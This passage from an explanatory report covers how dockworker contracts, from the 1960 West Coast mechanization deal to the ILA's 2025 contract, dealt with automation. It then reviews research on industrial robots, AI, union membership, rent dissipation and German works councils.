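The union gave employers the right to set the size of loads, within safe limits, wherever work methods had changed. Employers no longer had to pay longshoremen to handle cargo a second time on the dock when it arrived already stacked on pallets. The basic gang for general cargo became four men in the hold, two to attach the slings, a winch driver, a hatch tender and, in some ports, a gang boss. Employers had to add two to four men when the gang moved cargo by hand. If the union disputed the crew size for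 a new method, the employer could start with the crew it wanted and settle the dispute later.

In return, the employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. The money would pay for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and a guaranteed number of paid hours a week if the new methods, rather than slack trade, reduced the work. Employers also agreed not to lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity. If the union stopped work in breach of the deal, the employers could withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, about one day's share of their yearly payment.

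Only fully registered men, known as "A" men, qualified for the guarantees. "B" men were on probation, and employers hired casual workers on busy days when they had run out of "A" and "B" men. "B" men and casual workers had no claim on the fund and would lose work before "A" men did.

Over a third of the members who voted opposed the deal, and younger men were especially critical. Eric Hoffer, a longshoreman and well-known writer, objected that one generation had no right to sell conditions it had inherited from another. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* (2023) describes the approach of Bridges and his counterparts in management as measured and pragmatic, while Carlsson calls the agreement a submission. Carlsson estimates that it saved the industry about $200 million by 1966 and gave the workers about $29 million. The second figure equals the fund, so it probably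 leaves out the wage increases of those years. Even so, the employers seem to have kept most of the gain.

At first the guarantee cost almost nothing. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and by 1966 the fund had $13 million unspent. The union paid about 10,000 men $1,200 each. Its next contract dropped the weekly guarantee in favour of higher wages and a larger retirement bonus. This turned out to be a mistake, because the union needed the guarantee soon afterwards, in the late 1960s, when containers arrived in large numbers and productivity rose fastest.

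Longshoremen won the guarantee back through a strike in 1971 and 1972. About 15,000 of them closed the West Coast ports for 134 days, interrupted when a court ordered them back to work. The main issue was containers, especially who had the right to pack and unpack them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974). The settlement guaranteed "A" men 36 hours' pay a week and "B" men 18 hours, the first guarantee "B" men had received. The employers limited their contribution to $5.2 million a year.

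The number of ILWU longshoremen, clerks and foremen on the West Coast fell 31%, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. The union and the employers jointly restricted hiring, which limited the harm to regular workers because the workforce could shrink as men retired. Much of the harm fell on casual workers who got fewer days of work and on young men who were never hired. The figures do not count these two groups, so the total loss of work was probably greater than 31%.

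### Royalties on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union for dockers on the East and Gulf Coasts, obtained a different kind of compensation the same autumn. When an inland warehouse fills a container, dockers lose the work of loading its contents piece by piece. In November 1960 an arbitration board in New York ordered employers to pay a royalty on every ton that arrived in such a container. The rate was $1 on ships fitted largely for containers, 70 cents on partly converted ships and 35 cents on conventional ones.

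Employers still pay the 1960 royalty. The *Master Contract*, the current agreement between the ILA and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), reprints the 1960 award as an appendix. USMX represents shipping lines and terminal operators. The original royalty and another from 1977, each $1 a ton, fund cash payments to dockers on top of their wages. Further charges, mainly for health care and other benefits, bring the total to $5.60 a ton. The 1960 royalty has never risen with prices, but the ports now handle far more containers.

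The West Coast fund was a fixed sum for a fixed period, whereas the royalty grows with traffic and has no end date. If containers carry twice as much cargo, employers owe twice as much, however few dockers they need. Employers later negotiated a limit and kept half of the royalties on tonnage above it. The union won back the full amount in the 2025 contract, which could be worth tens of thousands of dollars a year to each docker at the busiest ports, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The ILA also takes 10% of royalties in dues, compared with 0.9% of ordinary pay, so its income depends partly on tonnage, not only on how many members have work.

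Royalties compensate dockers for lost work but don't directly preserve it. Air Freight News gives figures from Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the ILWU, for the decade after 1960. The number of registered dockers fell by 35% on the East and Gulf Coasts, from 27,998 to 18,197, but by only 10% on the West Coast, from 16,002 to 14,381. This fits the idea that the West Coast deal protected jobs better, though Fairley helped negotiate it. Wartime traffic across the Pacific also kept West Coast dockers busy, so the deal can't explain the whole difference.

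The ILWU tried to copy the royalty in 1972. Its strike settlement included a tax of $1 a ton on containers that non-members packed near the ports, to help pay for the new wage guarantee. Freight forwarders, who used Teamsters union members to pack containers, complained that the tax was an illegal attempt to stop shipping lines from using them, and a federal judge agreed within months.

### The 2024 strike and the new contract

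The ILA's contract expired on September 30, 2024, and its members walked out the next day, in their first coastwide strike since 1977. After three days the employers, who had recently profited greatly from a shipping boom, agreed to raise the top hourly rate by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63. The dockers returned to work, and the two sides postponed negotiations over automation.

*Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024) reported that the union halted talks in November because USMX wanted terms for semi-automated equipment, which does part of its work without human input and leaves the rest to an operator. In December the union's president, Harold Daggett, and his son Dennis, its executive vice-president, met President-elect Donald Trump, who publicly opposed port automation. The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, shortly before a second strike was due, and Harold Daggett gave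 Trump full credit. *U.S. dockworkers approve a 6-year contract that will avoid a strike* (Wiseman, 2025) reported that nearly 99% of voting members approved the deal.

The wage increases come in steps, and the top rate reaches $63 an hour only in October 2029. New dockers have started at $30 an hour since October 2026 and need four qualifying years to reach the top rate.

The International Longshoremen's Association (2025) announced that its members had won "full protection against automation", but their contract gives them less. It bans "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment until September 2030, and defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". Read literally, the ban covers very little, because a terminal with one person watching a screen would not meet that definition. The phrase dates from the previous contract, as FreightWaves' *ILA* reported when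 that deal went to a vote in 2018.

Other clauses have more practical effect. One bans remote operation of ship-to-shore cranes, the tall ones that lift containers on and off ships. Another requires the employer to keep work in the port area and give it to ILA members, even if technology allows people to do it from somewhere else. Otherwise, someone running a crane by video could sit in another state, out of reach of a picket line.

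For most other new technology, the contract lays down a procedure that an employer must complete before it even buys the equipment:

1. The employer notifies the union in writing, explaining what the technology does, how many people it needs and what work it creates.
2. The employer and the local union branches have 120 days to agree on terms.
3. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve what is left.
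4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days, who must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

The union can use this procedure to delay a machine by seven months or more, but it has no veto, because the arbitrator's ruling binds both sides. Still, the ILA has a stronger position than the ILWU accepted in 1960. On the West Coast, the employer could use its preferred crew while a dispute continued. Under the ILA contract, the employer has to wait for the outcome, so delay hurts the employer rather than the dockers.

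The union can also demand an independent audit of any technology that has gone through the procedure. An employer in breach owes $10,000 a day, which a large terminal can probably afford. But if the employer refuses to acknowledge the breach, the ILA may withhold labour, one of the few exceptions to the contract's ban on strikes.

The press appears to have reported no dispute over these clauses by early December 2026. This is only weak evidence that the clauses are working smoothly, since talks happen port by port and arbitration is usually private. The contract was also less than two years old, and a single proposal can take most of a year. In Australia, dockers have publicly objected to automation and AI (The Maritime Executive, *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront*).

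### One operator, several cranes

Most of the trouble in 2024 was over rail-mounted gantry cranes, which straddle the stacks of containers in a terminal's yard. At a conventional terminal, an operator guides a yard crane through each move. A semi-automated crane travels part of the way by itself and needs a person only to pick up or set down the container, which can be done from an office by video.

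Suppose each move takes four minutes and needs an operator for one of those minutes. One operator could serve up to four cranes, switching from screen to screen, although the cranes would sometimes wait. A yard with twelve cranes would need at least three operators at a time instead of twelve. Three East Coast terminals already had semi-automated cranes when the two sides reached their deal, one in Bayonne, New Jersey, and two in Virginia.

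Labor Notes reported in January 2025, before the contract was public, that employers would add one job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use. The printed contract is narrower, because existing cranes keep their present crews. For new cranes, the minimum is "one operator per machine while both gate and vessel operations are occurring simultaneously", meaning when the terminal is handling both trucks and a ship. When there is only a ship, the union and the employer negotiate the number locally.

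During busy hours, then, the twelve new cranes in the example would need twelve operators again. Labor Notes still expects semi-automation to reduce the total amount of work, because conventional terminals assign "one or more" operators to each crane, and the total can fall even with an extra job per crane. If two operators take turns on each conventional crane, four cranes employ eight people. With semi-automation, the same four cranes would employ five, one remote operator plus one added worker per crane. But if each conventional crane had only one operator, employment would rise from four to five. The prediction therefore depends on how many operators terminals assigned to each crane before. Labor Notes adds that the new jobs in New Jersey will be in maintenance, so a displaced crane operator would need different skills to take one.

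The printed terms leave employers two other ways to save labour. They can try to negotiate smaller crews for hours when the gates are closed, and they can move more containers with each crane, since minimum staffing depends on the number of cranes. Virginia's port planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its existing 116. The old cranes keep their current crews, and the new rule should apply to the added ones.

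### Automated terminals in Southern California

The ILWU made a different trade in 2008. It accepted that "robotics and other technologies will replace a certain number of equipment operators" (West Coast contract, quoted in Pacific Maritime Association, 2019). In exchange, its members got the work of maintaining and repairing the new machines. One terminal at Long Beach now has driverless trucks and cranes without operators, which the ILA's contract would forbid. At Pier 400 in Los Angeles, owned by the Danish shipping group Maersk, automated carriers move containers around part of the yard.

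The two sides disagree about how many jobs automation has eliminated. According to a video Harold Daggett showed at an ILA convention in 2023, automation at Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated some 600 dockworkers' jobs. Maersk responded with figures from the employers' association showing that the number of people working in the local ILWU branch rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022 (S&P Global, 2023).

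Both claims could be true. The employers counted everyone who was paid for at least one hour, so a docker whose work fell from five days a week to one would still count as employed. Their count also combined both ports, including terminals with no automation, and covered years when the pandemic had sharply increased imports. The union's figure came from a campaign video. A much better test would compare hours worked per container at the automated terminals before and after the change.

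In 2023 the ILWU won a contract that specifies how many mechanics automated terminals must employ, but it failed to get larger crews for some equipment at conventional terminals. The mechanics' jobs also give the union power, because an automated terminal can't run for long without people to repair its machines. As with the two technicians in the bargaining model, the union may remain strong with far fewer members, although that does little for crane drivers who can't become mechanics.

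### Whether automation makes ports more productive

Employers say that American ports are falling behind more automated ones such as Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. Such comparisons are difficult because ports do different work. Singapore, for example, mostly transfers containers from one ship to another, so it handles fewer trucks and trains. "Productivity" can also mean several things, such as how quickly a ship can leave, how many containers fit on an acre or how many hours of labour each container takes.

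The employers' best argument is that most ports have little room to expand, and rail-mounted cranes can stack containers more tightly. USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) gives the example of a terminal that could handle no more than 775,000 containers a year. After it installed these cranes, its volume nearly doubled, and its dockers' hours rose by the same proportion.

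If that is right, semi-automation can create work for dockers, since the terminal could not have handled the extra cargo otherwise. But it also means each container took as much labour as before, so the terminal gained by using land better, not by saving labour. USMX chose the example during a dispute, and one terminal can't show what would happen along a whole coast. Some of the terminal's new cargo may have come from other ports where ILA members work.

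Los Angeles and Long Beach each reported record cargo for September 2026, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the ports have both automated and conventional terminals, and cargo volume is a better measure of trade than of efficiency.

The union's reply is partly about who benefits. Daggett described Pier 400 as "jobs lost in America and profits sent back to Copenhagen". The ILA also disputes the need to remove the operator. According to an appendix to its contract, people with cameras, sensors and controls that stop a load from swinging can place containers two inches apart, with "precision comparable to automation". USMX signed that document, so the employers have accepted the point at least on paper. The claim covers accuracy but not the cost of employing operators.

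Some employers say dockers could make automation unnecessary by working better. John Nardi, who heads the employers' group for the port of New York and New Jersey, told the ILA's 2023 convention that with good enough performance and productivity, "there is no need for automation". Daggett seems to accept part of this. When he told members about the new deal, he warned that they had to stop missing shifts, because reliability was critical to the case against automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (2025). The contract requires every port to have an absenteeism policy.

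## Industrial robots and union membership

Dockers could protect their pay partly because a small workforce can shut every port on a coast. Few factory workers have that power, and most industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint, lift and assemble, are installed in factories. Robots spread quickly from the mid-1990s, while the share of workers in unions kept falling in most rich countries. Several researchers have studied whether robots caused any of that fall.

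In theory, robots could raise or lower union membership, and Haapanala, Parolin and Marx (2022), in *Blame the Robots?*, list reasons for both. A machine operator who fears for his job may join a union to get a say in how the company uses robots. Or he may conclude that a strike can't win much from an employer whose robots keep working, and decide not to pay dues. Robots also change who works in a factory, bringing in engineers who may want different things from a contract than operators do. Even if nobody changes their mind about unions, robots may remove jobs where unions are strong, leaving more people working where unions are weak.

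### Estimating union density in each region

*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 West European countries from 2002 to 2018. Most of these countries publish only national figures for union density, and 15 national figures are too few to separate the effect of robots from that of other changes in those years. The researchers therefore estimated density by region and industry, in two steps.

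The researchers first used the European Social Survey, which asks people whether they belong to a union, to estimate how likely each type of worker was to be a member. One type might be women in their thirties with a master's degree who work as doctors in Lombardy. They then used census data to count the workers of each type in each region. If half of a region's workers are of a type with a 50% chance of membership and half are of a type with a 10% chance, the region's estimated union density is 30%. Statisticians call this multilevel regression with poststratification. It works even where the survey reached few people, because the model also uses data on similar workers elsewhere in the country.

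The researchers checked their estimates against official records in Norway and Finland and a separate survey in Britain. The estimates accounted for more than 90% of the variation in regional union density in all three countries, and for 64% to 85% of the variation between industries. Across the 15 countries, density fell by about 3.8 percentage points per decade and fell fastest in regions where it had been high.

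### Linking the decline to robots

The robot figures cover whole national industries, so Agnolin and colleagues had to work out how exposed each region was. For each industry, they multiplied two numbers and then added up the results:

Exposure = sum over industries of (industry's early share of the region's jobs) × (robots the industry recently added nationwide, per worker)

Suppose car plants employed 10% of a region's workers before robots spread, and the country's car industry has since added 20 robots for every 1,000 workers. The car industry then adds two robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure, whether or not the local plants bought any.

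Comparing exposure with density could mislead, because strong unions may give employers a reason to buy robots, which would make robots seem to go with high membership. Agnolin and colleagues therefore compared each region with its own past and with other regions of the same country in the same year, which removes the effects of nationwide changes such as a new labour law. They also replaced actual robot purchases with a prediction based on worldwide progress in computing, measured by the price of computers, the speed of processors and the number of transistors on a chip. This progress makes robots cheaper and better everywhere, but it matters most in regions where many people do work that robots can do. A union in Turin has no influence over the price of computers, so if density falls most where the prediction is highest, the union can't have caused both.

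This method, known as instrumental variables, assumes that progress in computing affected unions in these regions only through robots. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because cheaper computers also improved other factory machinery and made it easier to manage suppliers abroad, and both could have eliminated jobs in the same regions. Chinese imports are another concern. The researchers say that robots came after the import surge had peaked, but by their own dating the surge lasted until the financial crisis of 2007, which overlaps with the first years of their data. Still, the result remained after many checks, including leaving out the car industry, leaving out the largest regions and allowing separate trends for regions with different skill levels.

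In the main result, one standard deviation more robot exposure, which the researchers equate to 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered regional union density by 34.4% of a standard deviation. (A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies.) The standard deviation of density is only 0.53 percentage points once lasting differences between regions and each country's yearly changes are removed, so the effect is about 0.18 points, roughly what the average region was already losing every six months. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the effect could be as small as 0.04 points or as large as 0.32.

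The result also cannot show how much of Europe's total decline was due to robots, because comparing regions within a country leaves out any effect robots had on the country as a whole.

### Jobs moving to less unionised industries

Agnolin and colleagues attribute the loss to a compositional effect, the movement of jobs between industries. Suppose 40% of manufacturing workers and 15% of service workers belong to a union. If manufacturing has 30% of the jobs, overall density is 0.30 × 40 + 0.70 × 15 = 22.5%. Robots then reduce manufacturing's share to 20%, and the people who would have worked there take service jobs instead. Overall density falls to 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 15 = 20%, although it has not changed within either industry. The manufacturing union loses a third of its members and their dues, which is more than the fall in overall density suggests.

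Two findings support this account. Industries that added more robots saw their share of national employment fall, and industries that were more unionised in 2002 later added more robots. *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, a summary for a general audience published by IZA World of Labor, explains why the growing service industries are hard to organise. Car plants are large and their jobs fairly stable, so one successful campaign can bring in many members who stay for years. Shops, hotels and care providers are often small, and their staff change jobs frequently. Logistics has also grown, partly because automated factories produce more goods to move, but its workers are often isolated from one another and work for subcontractors that a manufacturer can easily replace.

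Agnolin and colleagues found no clear fall in union density within the industries that added the most robots, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule one out: one standard deviation more exposure could have lowered an industry's density by 1.1 points or raised it by about as much. Density can also hold up for years in a plant that shrinks by hiring fewer people, as European manufacturers that automated mainly did, because long-serving workers are more likely than new ones to be union members.

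The researchers' method of estimating density also makes a compositional result more likely. In the main version of their model, the chance that a given type of worker belongs to a union follows a single national trend, so estimated density in two regions of a country can diverge almost only through changes in who works there. If car workers in one region left their union while similar workers elsewhere stayed, the estimates would capture little of the difference. When the researchers let groups of industries follow separate trends, the effect was somewhat smaller, at 28% of a standard deviation. This version helps account for differences between industries but not between regions.

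The study is good evidence that robots moved work out of unionised industries. It is much weaker evidence on whether robots changed workers' views of unions, although the IZA summary concludes that the decline is not simply due to "waning worker interest".

### Why another study found no effect

Haapanala and colleagues, in a working paper from the University of Antwerp, used the same European survey for the same years and reached a different conclusion. They studied individual workers in 18 European countries and the United States, and found no statistically significant negative effect on membership with either of their two measures of automation. They also found that membership would have fallen further if industrial and routine jobs had kept their 2002 share of employment.

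The first finding is compatible with that of Agnolin and colleagues, who also found no clear fall in union membership among the workers most exposed to robots. Comparing individuals can easily miss the effect of workers moving into different kinds of jobs. If robots lead someone to take a warehouse job instead of a job in a car plant, the survey records an ordinary warehouse worker with an ordinary chance of being in a union. An effect of 0.18 points is also small enough to go undetected in a survey. Agnolin and colleagues' estimate was less than half as large before they applied their prediction from computing.

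The changing mix of jobs can hurt or help unions, depending on where the new jobs are. The second finding is therefore not necessarily a contradiction, even though one team says the change hurt unions and the other says it helped them. Haapanala and colleagues found that teachers and health professionals were among the workers most likely to be union members. If the manufacturing jobs lost in the example above had reappeared in schools and hospitals where half the staff belong to a union, density would have risen from 22.5% to 23.5%.

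Haapanala and colleagues counted every change in the mix of occupations, including the growth of schools and hospitals, which has little to do with robots. Agnolin and colleagues compared regions with more and fewer robots, so their results exclude nationwide growth in teaching. Both could be right if the mix of jobs in Europe became more favourable to unions overall, but less so in the regions with the most robots. That seems the most likely explanation, though neither team tested it.

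Haapanala and colleagues put more weight on national institutions, which they examined through industrial unions in Germany, Finland and the United States. One such institution is the Ghent system, used in Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Belgium, in which unions or funds linked to them run unemployment insurance. A worker there who expects to lose her job to a robot has an extra reason to join a union, even if it can't prevent the loss.

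### Membership, strikes and votes in Congress

Unions can lose political influence as well as members. Balcázar (2022), in *Unions and robots*, looked for both losses in American congressional districts between 2004 and 2014. The method resembles the European one, except that Balcázar predicted American robot adoption from adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States.

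For each additional robot per 1,000 workers per year, a district lost 2.6% of its union members, or about 700 people, and its union density fell by 0.07 percentage points, compared with a long-run national decline of about 0.3 points a year. About 139 fewer workers took part in collective bargaining. The number of workers on strike did not change significantly, but unions may still have lost power, because a union that expects the machines to keep running during a strike may settle for less without stopping work.

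Balcázar thinks that robots made skilled workers in particular less interested in unions. Robots make these workers more productive, while union contracts tend to narrow the pay gap between them and everyone else, so they may do better alone. Consistent with this, the fall in density was larger in districts where the share of college graduates had grown most between 1970 and 1990. This evidence is indirect because it describes districts, not the people who left unions or never joined. Balcázar's argument also suggests a limit to the example of the two technicians who gained so much by bargaining together, since they might prefer a union of their own to one that shares their gains with the rest of the plant.

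Balcázar measured unions' political influence using the AFL-CIO's record of how often members of Congress vote the way the federation wants. One more robot per 1,000 workers made a pro-union vote about 1.2 percentage points less likely. Balcázar gives the figure as two points in the abstract, and the estimates range from 0.7 to 1.8 depending on the controls. Workers also became less likely to donate to campaigns, though total donations from labour did not fall significantly. Balcázar argues that legislators ignored unions because the unions had shrunk. The Democrats' share of the vote did not change significantly, which counts against the alternative explanation that robots changed what voters wanted by taking their jobs.

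Later research casts doubt on the membership figures in this study. Balcázar relied on the reports that unions must file with the Department of Labor and considered them highly accurate, because false reporting is punishable. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ahlquist and Thai (2026) show that researchers who use these reports place members in the wrong locations, because they count all of a union's members at its office address. New York State United Teachers reports about 698,000 members from an office in Albany County, which helps to give the county a union density of 210%. Branches of the airline pilots' union all file from one address in McLean, Virginia.

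Ahlquist and Thai compared the filings with estimates based on the government's main labour survey. The two agreed well for states, but the correlation fell to around 0.3 for congressional districts (1 would be a perfect match). The estimated effect of Chinese imports on union density also varied in size depending on which data they used and, for 2007 to 2014, in direction. Balcázar studied changes over time, so an error that stays the same every year matters less than it would in a comparison at a single point in time. But if a union with members in many states grows or shrinks, the whole change still appears in the district where it has its office. Such errors could affect Balcázar's explanation of the voting result, which relies on the filings, but not the result itself.

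Ahlquist and Thai made their survey-based estimates with the same technique that Agnolin and colleagues used. These estimates matched direct survey results for large counties much better than the filings did, though they understated differences between places within a state. This partly supports the European study's approach.

An average effect may also hide large differences between places. Becher and Stegmueller's *Machines Against Workers?* found that the effect of robots on unionisation varied significantly across 722 local US labour markets. Ahlquist and Thai list this work among the studies that use union filings, so it may have the same weakness.

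In an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, *The Impact of Automation Risk on Union Membership*, Kim (2025) used the government survey instead. Kim expected automation to drive workers into unions, but found that one more robot per 100 workers lowered an industry's unionisation rate by 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points in 15 American industries between 2004 and 2021. If this estimate is right, robots reduced unionisation within industries, an effect that Agnolin and colleagues did not detect in Europe. But 15 industries is a small sample, and Kim did not account for imports or for state laws that restrict union dues.

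According to Kim's data, the United States had 123,663 industrial robots in 2004, fewer than one per 1,000 workers. Balcázar estimates what happens when a district adds one robot per 1,000 workers every year, so each year's increase is larger than the total number per worker that the country had accumulated by 2004. Most districts added far fewer, so robots probably explain only a small part of the decline in American unions over that decade.

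### From factory robots to AI in offices

All these studies end before AI was widely used in offices, and AI affects different workers than robots do. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, a 2025 study of American jobs, rates high-wage jobs as more exposed to AI, and it warns against assuming that AI will affect wages and unemployment as robots did. In the United States, the compositional effect could therefore be reversed, raising union density. The calculation on Fong's figures showed that density can rise when people in poorly unionised professions lose their jobs and find no other work. It can also rise if they move to jobs where unions are stronger. Suppose office occupations make up 20% of jobs and have 4% density, while density is 11.5% everywhere else, making overall density 10%. If AI eliminates half the office jobs and everyone affected finds a typical job in another occupation,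 overall density rises to 10.75%.

The outcome could be quite different in Sweden, where many office workers are union members. The robot studies therefore suggest how to analyse AI's effect on union membership, but their estimates can't be applied to it directly. That effect depends on how unionised the shrinking and growing jobs are, and the unionisation rate of the growing jobs is still largely a guess.

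Early research suggests that the link between newer technologies and union membership depends on what the technology does. In *When Technology Manages*, Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani used survey data from 2012 to 2024 to link occupations in 15 countries to different digital tools. Workers in occupations exposed to machine learning or remote monitoring were more likely to be union members. They also had less autonomy and were less satisfied with their jobs. Workers exposed to food-ordering platforms were less likely to be members and felt less secure. This fits the idea that unwelcome technology gives people a reason to organise, but that they need stable jobs and contact with colleagues to do it. However, these are associations, and some exposed occupations may have had strong unions long before the software arrived.

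AI may also affect whom unions can recruit. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares employment of Americans aged 22 to 24 with that of people aged 35 to 44. In the industries most exposed to AI, employment of the younger group had fallen relative to that of the older group, and this relative decline was about 40% larger where union membership had been above the median before ChatGPT appeared. The comparison is descriptive, and the more unionised states and industries differ from the rest in many other ways. But if employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people, unions could keep most of their current members for years but have few people to replace them when they retire.

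## Whether unions speed up automation, and who loses the jobs

Agnolin and colleagues found that Western European industries with more union members in 2002 went on to add more robots. Many economists would have predicted this, because when a union raises pay, it also raises the amount an employer can save by buying a machine. The union may therefore hasten the job losses its members fear.

### When a union wage makes a machine worth buying

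Suppose a machine does one person's work and costs $30 an hour. Workers with the necessary skills earn $25 at most firms, but a union at one firm has negotiated $35. Only the unionised firm has a reason to buy the machine, which saves it $5 an hour. If the cost of such machines falls by $1 a year, the unionised firm will automate about ten years before the others, because it saves money once the cost drops below $35 and they save money only once it drops below $25. In this example, the union affects when the job disappears more than whether it does.

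The displaced worker moves from a $35-an-hour job to one that pays $25, losing $10 an hour. The firm gains $5 an hour, because the machine costs $30 an hour, which is $5 more than the worker's time is worth elsewhere.

Both sides would do better if the worker stayed on for $29 an hour. But unions usually negotiate one rate for everyone in a job. If the machine can replace only 10 of the firm's 100 workers, cutting everyone's pay to $29 would leave the members as a group $500 an hour worse off than losing the ten jobs. Most members would probably vote against the cut.

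Employers may also automate to weaken a union. In the earlier bargaining model, machines that could preserve half of a company's revenue during a strike reduced the daily wage bill from 60 to 35. The company would have paid up to 25 a day for those machines even if they added nothing to normal production. This motive should be strongest where a company has spent heavily on a plant it can't resell, because the union can then demand more without driving the company away, a problem economists call holdup.

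International evidence fits the holdup explanation. Presidente (2023), in *Institutions, Holdup, and Automation*, found more investment in robots in countries with labour-friendly institutions, especially in industries with high sunk costs. In an earlier version (2020), Presidente warned that giving workers more bargaining power might therefore reduce their employment opportunities. These are correlations, and countries with strong unions differ from others in many ways, but the pattern across industries is harder to explain without holdup.

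However, employers without a union can also have too strong an incentive to automate. In the earlier example of a town with one hospital, hiring an eleventh nurse at $42 an hour would have added $62 an hour to the wage bill. If a machine could do her work for $50 an hour, the hospital would buy the machine. A union rate of $42 for everyone would make it cheaper to hire the nurse. *Monopsony and Automation* (2023) models this incentive formally. A union is therefore likely to speed up automation if it pushes pay above the competitive level, but it may slow automation if an employer was holding pay below that level.

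### Rent dissipation

*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studied the $35 worker's problem across the whole American economy. It defines a worker's rent as pay above what that worker could earn elsewhere, leaving out extra pay for unpleasant work or special skills. Sources of rents include unions, licensing rules and employers who pay well so that staff work hard. Whatever its source, a rent makes a job a more attractive target for automation. The paper uses the term "dissipation" because the employer captures only part of the rent the worker loses. In the example, the worker lost $10 an hour and the firm recovered only half of it.

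To estimate how much this mattered, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants, and estimated how much of each group's work machines and software took over between 1980 and 2016. For every 10 percentage points of a group's tasks lost to automation, wages fell relative to less exposed groups, by about 16% among the group's lower-paid members and by 25% to 30% between its 70th and 90th wage percentiles. They interpret the difference as lost rents, meaning that some people had unusually good jobs for workers with their background and automation pushed them into ordinary ones. As a check, they identified jobs that people seldom quit, since a low quit rate suggests that a job pays better than the alternatives. Exposed groups had moved out of these jobs.

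On average, the automated jobs had paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 52% of the growth in wage inequality between the groups to automation, and 10 of those 52 percentage points to the loss of this extra pay (rents). Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, a news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributes a fifth of the overall growth in income inequality to lost rents, which is too high because the fifth is a share of automation's contribution only.

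They estimate that lost rents offset 60% to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. An example using their numbers shows how the offset can be so large. A machine might replace a worker who earns 135 but could earn only 100 elsewhere. They assume that automation saves about 30% of the cost of the work, which is 40.5 here. The worker loses 35 by moving to an ordinary job, so the economy gains only 5.5, and the loss offsets 86% of the saving. As Acemoglu told Dizikes, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." The researchers estimate that automation raised American productivity by only 0.3% to 1.3% over 36 years, rather than the 3% it would have without the lost rents.

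The result depends heavily on the assumed saving. If automation cut costs by 50%, the same worker's loss would offset only about half of the gain. The estimates also cover rents from every source, so they don't show how much unions contributed. American unions were shrinking throughout these years, which would have lowered the pay of better-paid workers without degrees even without automation. That decline could explain some of the loss that the researchers attribute to automation.

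Cutting the union wage to $25 would remove the waste, but so would making the employer bear the displaced worker's loss, which it now ignores. If the firm in the first example had to compensate the worker for the lost $10 an hour, it would buy the machine only when it cost less than $25, just as its non-union rivals would. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, too few people work in the high-rent jobs to begin with, and the economy would produce more if employers put more people into them.

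### What works councils do when robots arrive

Few employers pay compensation of that kind, but rules on dismissal, retraining and consultation can have a similar effect. Germany is a good place to test this. Employees in any German workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which has legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent. The council can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it, and it has a say over working hours and monitoring, but it has no mandate to bargain over wages. Councils therefore make workers harder to dismiss but don't raise pay much, whereas an American union contract often makes workers both harder to dismiss and better paid.

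About 40% of German employees have a works council, mostly in large workplaces. *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) uses records on 17,721 production workers at 718 plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. It pairs each worker at a robot-adopting plant with a similar worker at a plant without robots, where either both plants had a works council or neither did. This pairing makes it possible to compare the effect of robots with and without a council.

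At plants with a works council, the arrival of robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay. At plants without one, robots had no such effect, and three years later workers were about 1 point less likely to have a job anywhere, or about 3 points less likely if they were 55 or over. Councils also seem to have prevented wage cuts for people in routine manual jobs, whose pay ended up about 3.5% higher than it would otherwise have been.

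A council's protection mattered only where employers could easily have replaced their workers. Where labour was scarce, managers kept their workers with or without one. So a council may add little in a boom, when workers have other options.

Findeisen and colleagues also looked at how these plants kept their workers. Before robots were adopted, the share of staff receiving training in a given year was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with a council. The gap widened to about 15 points around adoption, then shrank. Plants with councils bought no fewer robots, but more of their robots were large, powerful machines that work behind a safety fence. Their lead in output per worker (measured by value added) grew from about 12% before adoption to 30% afterwards.

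The researchers argue that councils raise the cost of displacing people and so discourage managers from buying machines that save little. But plants with councils did not adopt robots less often, which makes this explanation less convincing. Perhaps managers who had to keep their workers chose better machines rather than fewer. Better-run plants might also be more likely to have both a council and good robots, and the researchers treat this part of their study as descriptive.

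Evidence from other countries also gives little support to the idea that worker representation keeps new technology out. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that, in a survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representatives made more use of advanced technology. An earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also reported more training and no sign of job losses. A single survey can't establish the cause. High labour costs could have led employers to buy the machines, as in the $35 example, or consultation could have made workers more willing to accept them.

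The German councils' help did not extend to potential new hires. Plants with a council hired significantly fewer new people around the time the robots arrived, although their total employment changed no differently from that of other plants.

### Current members and future workers

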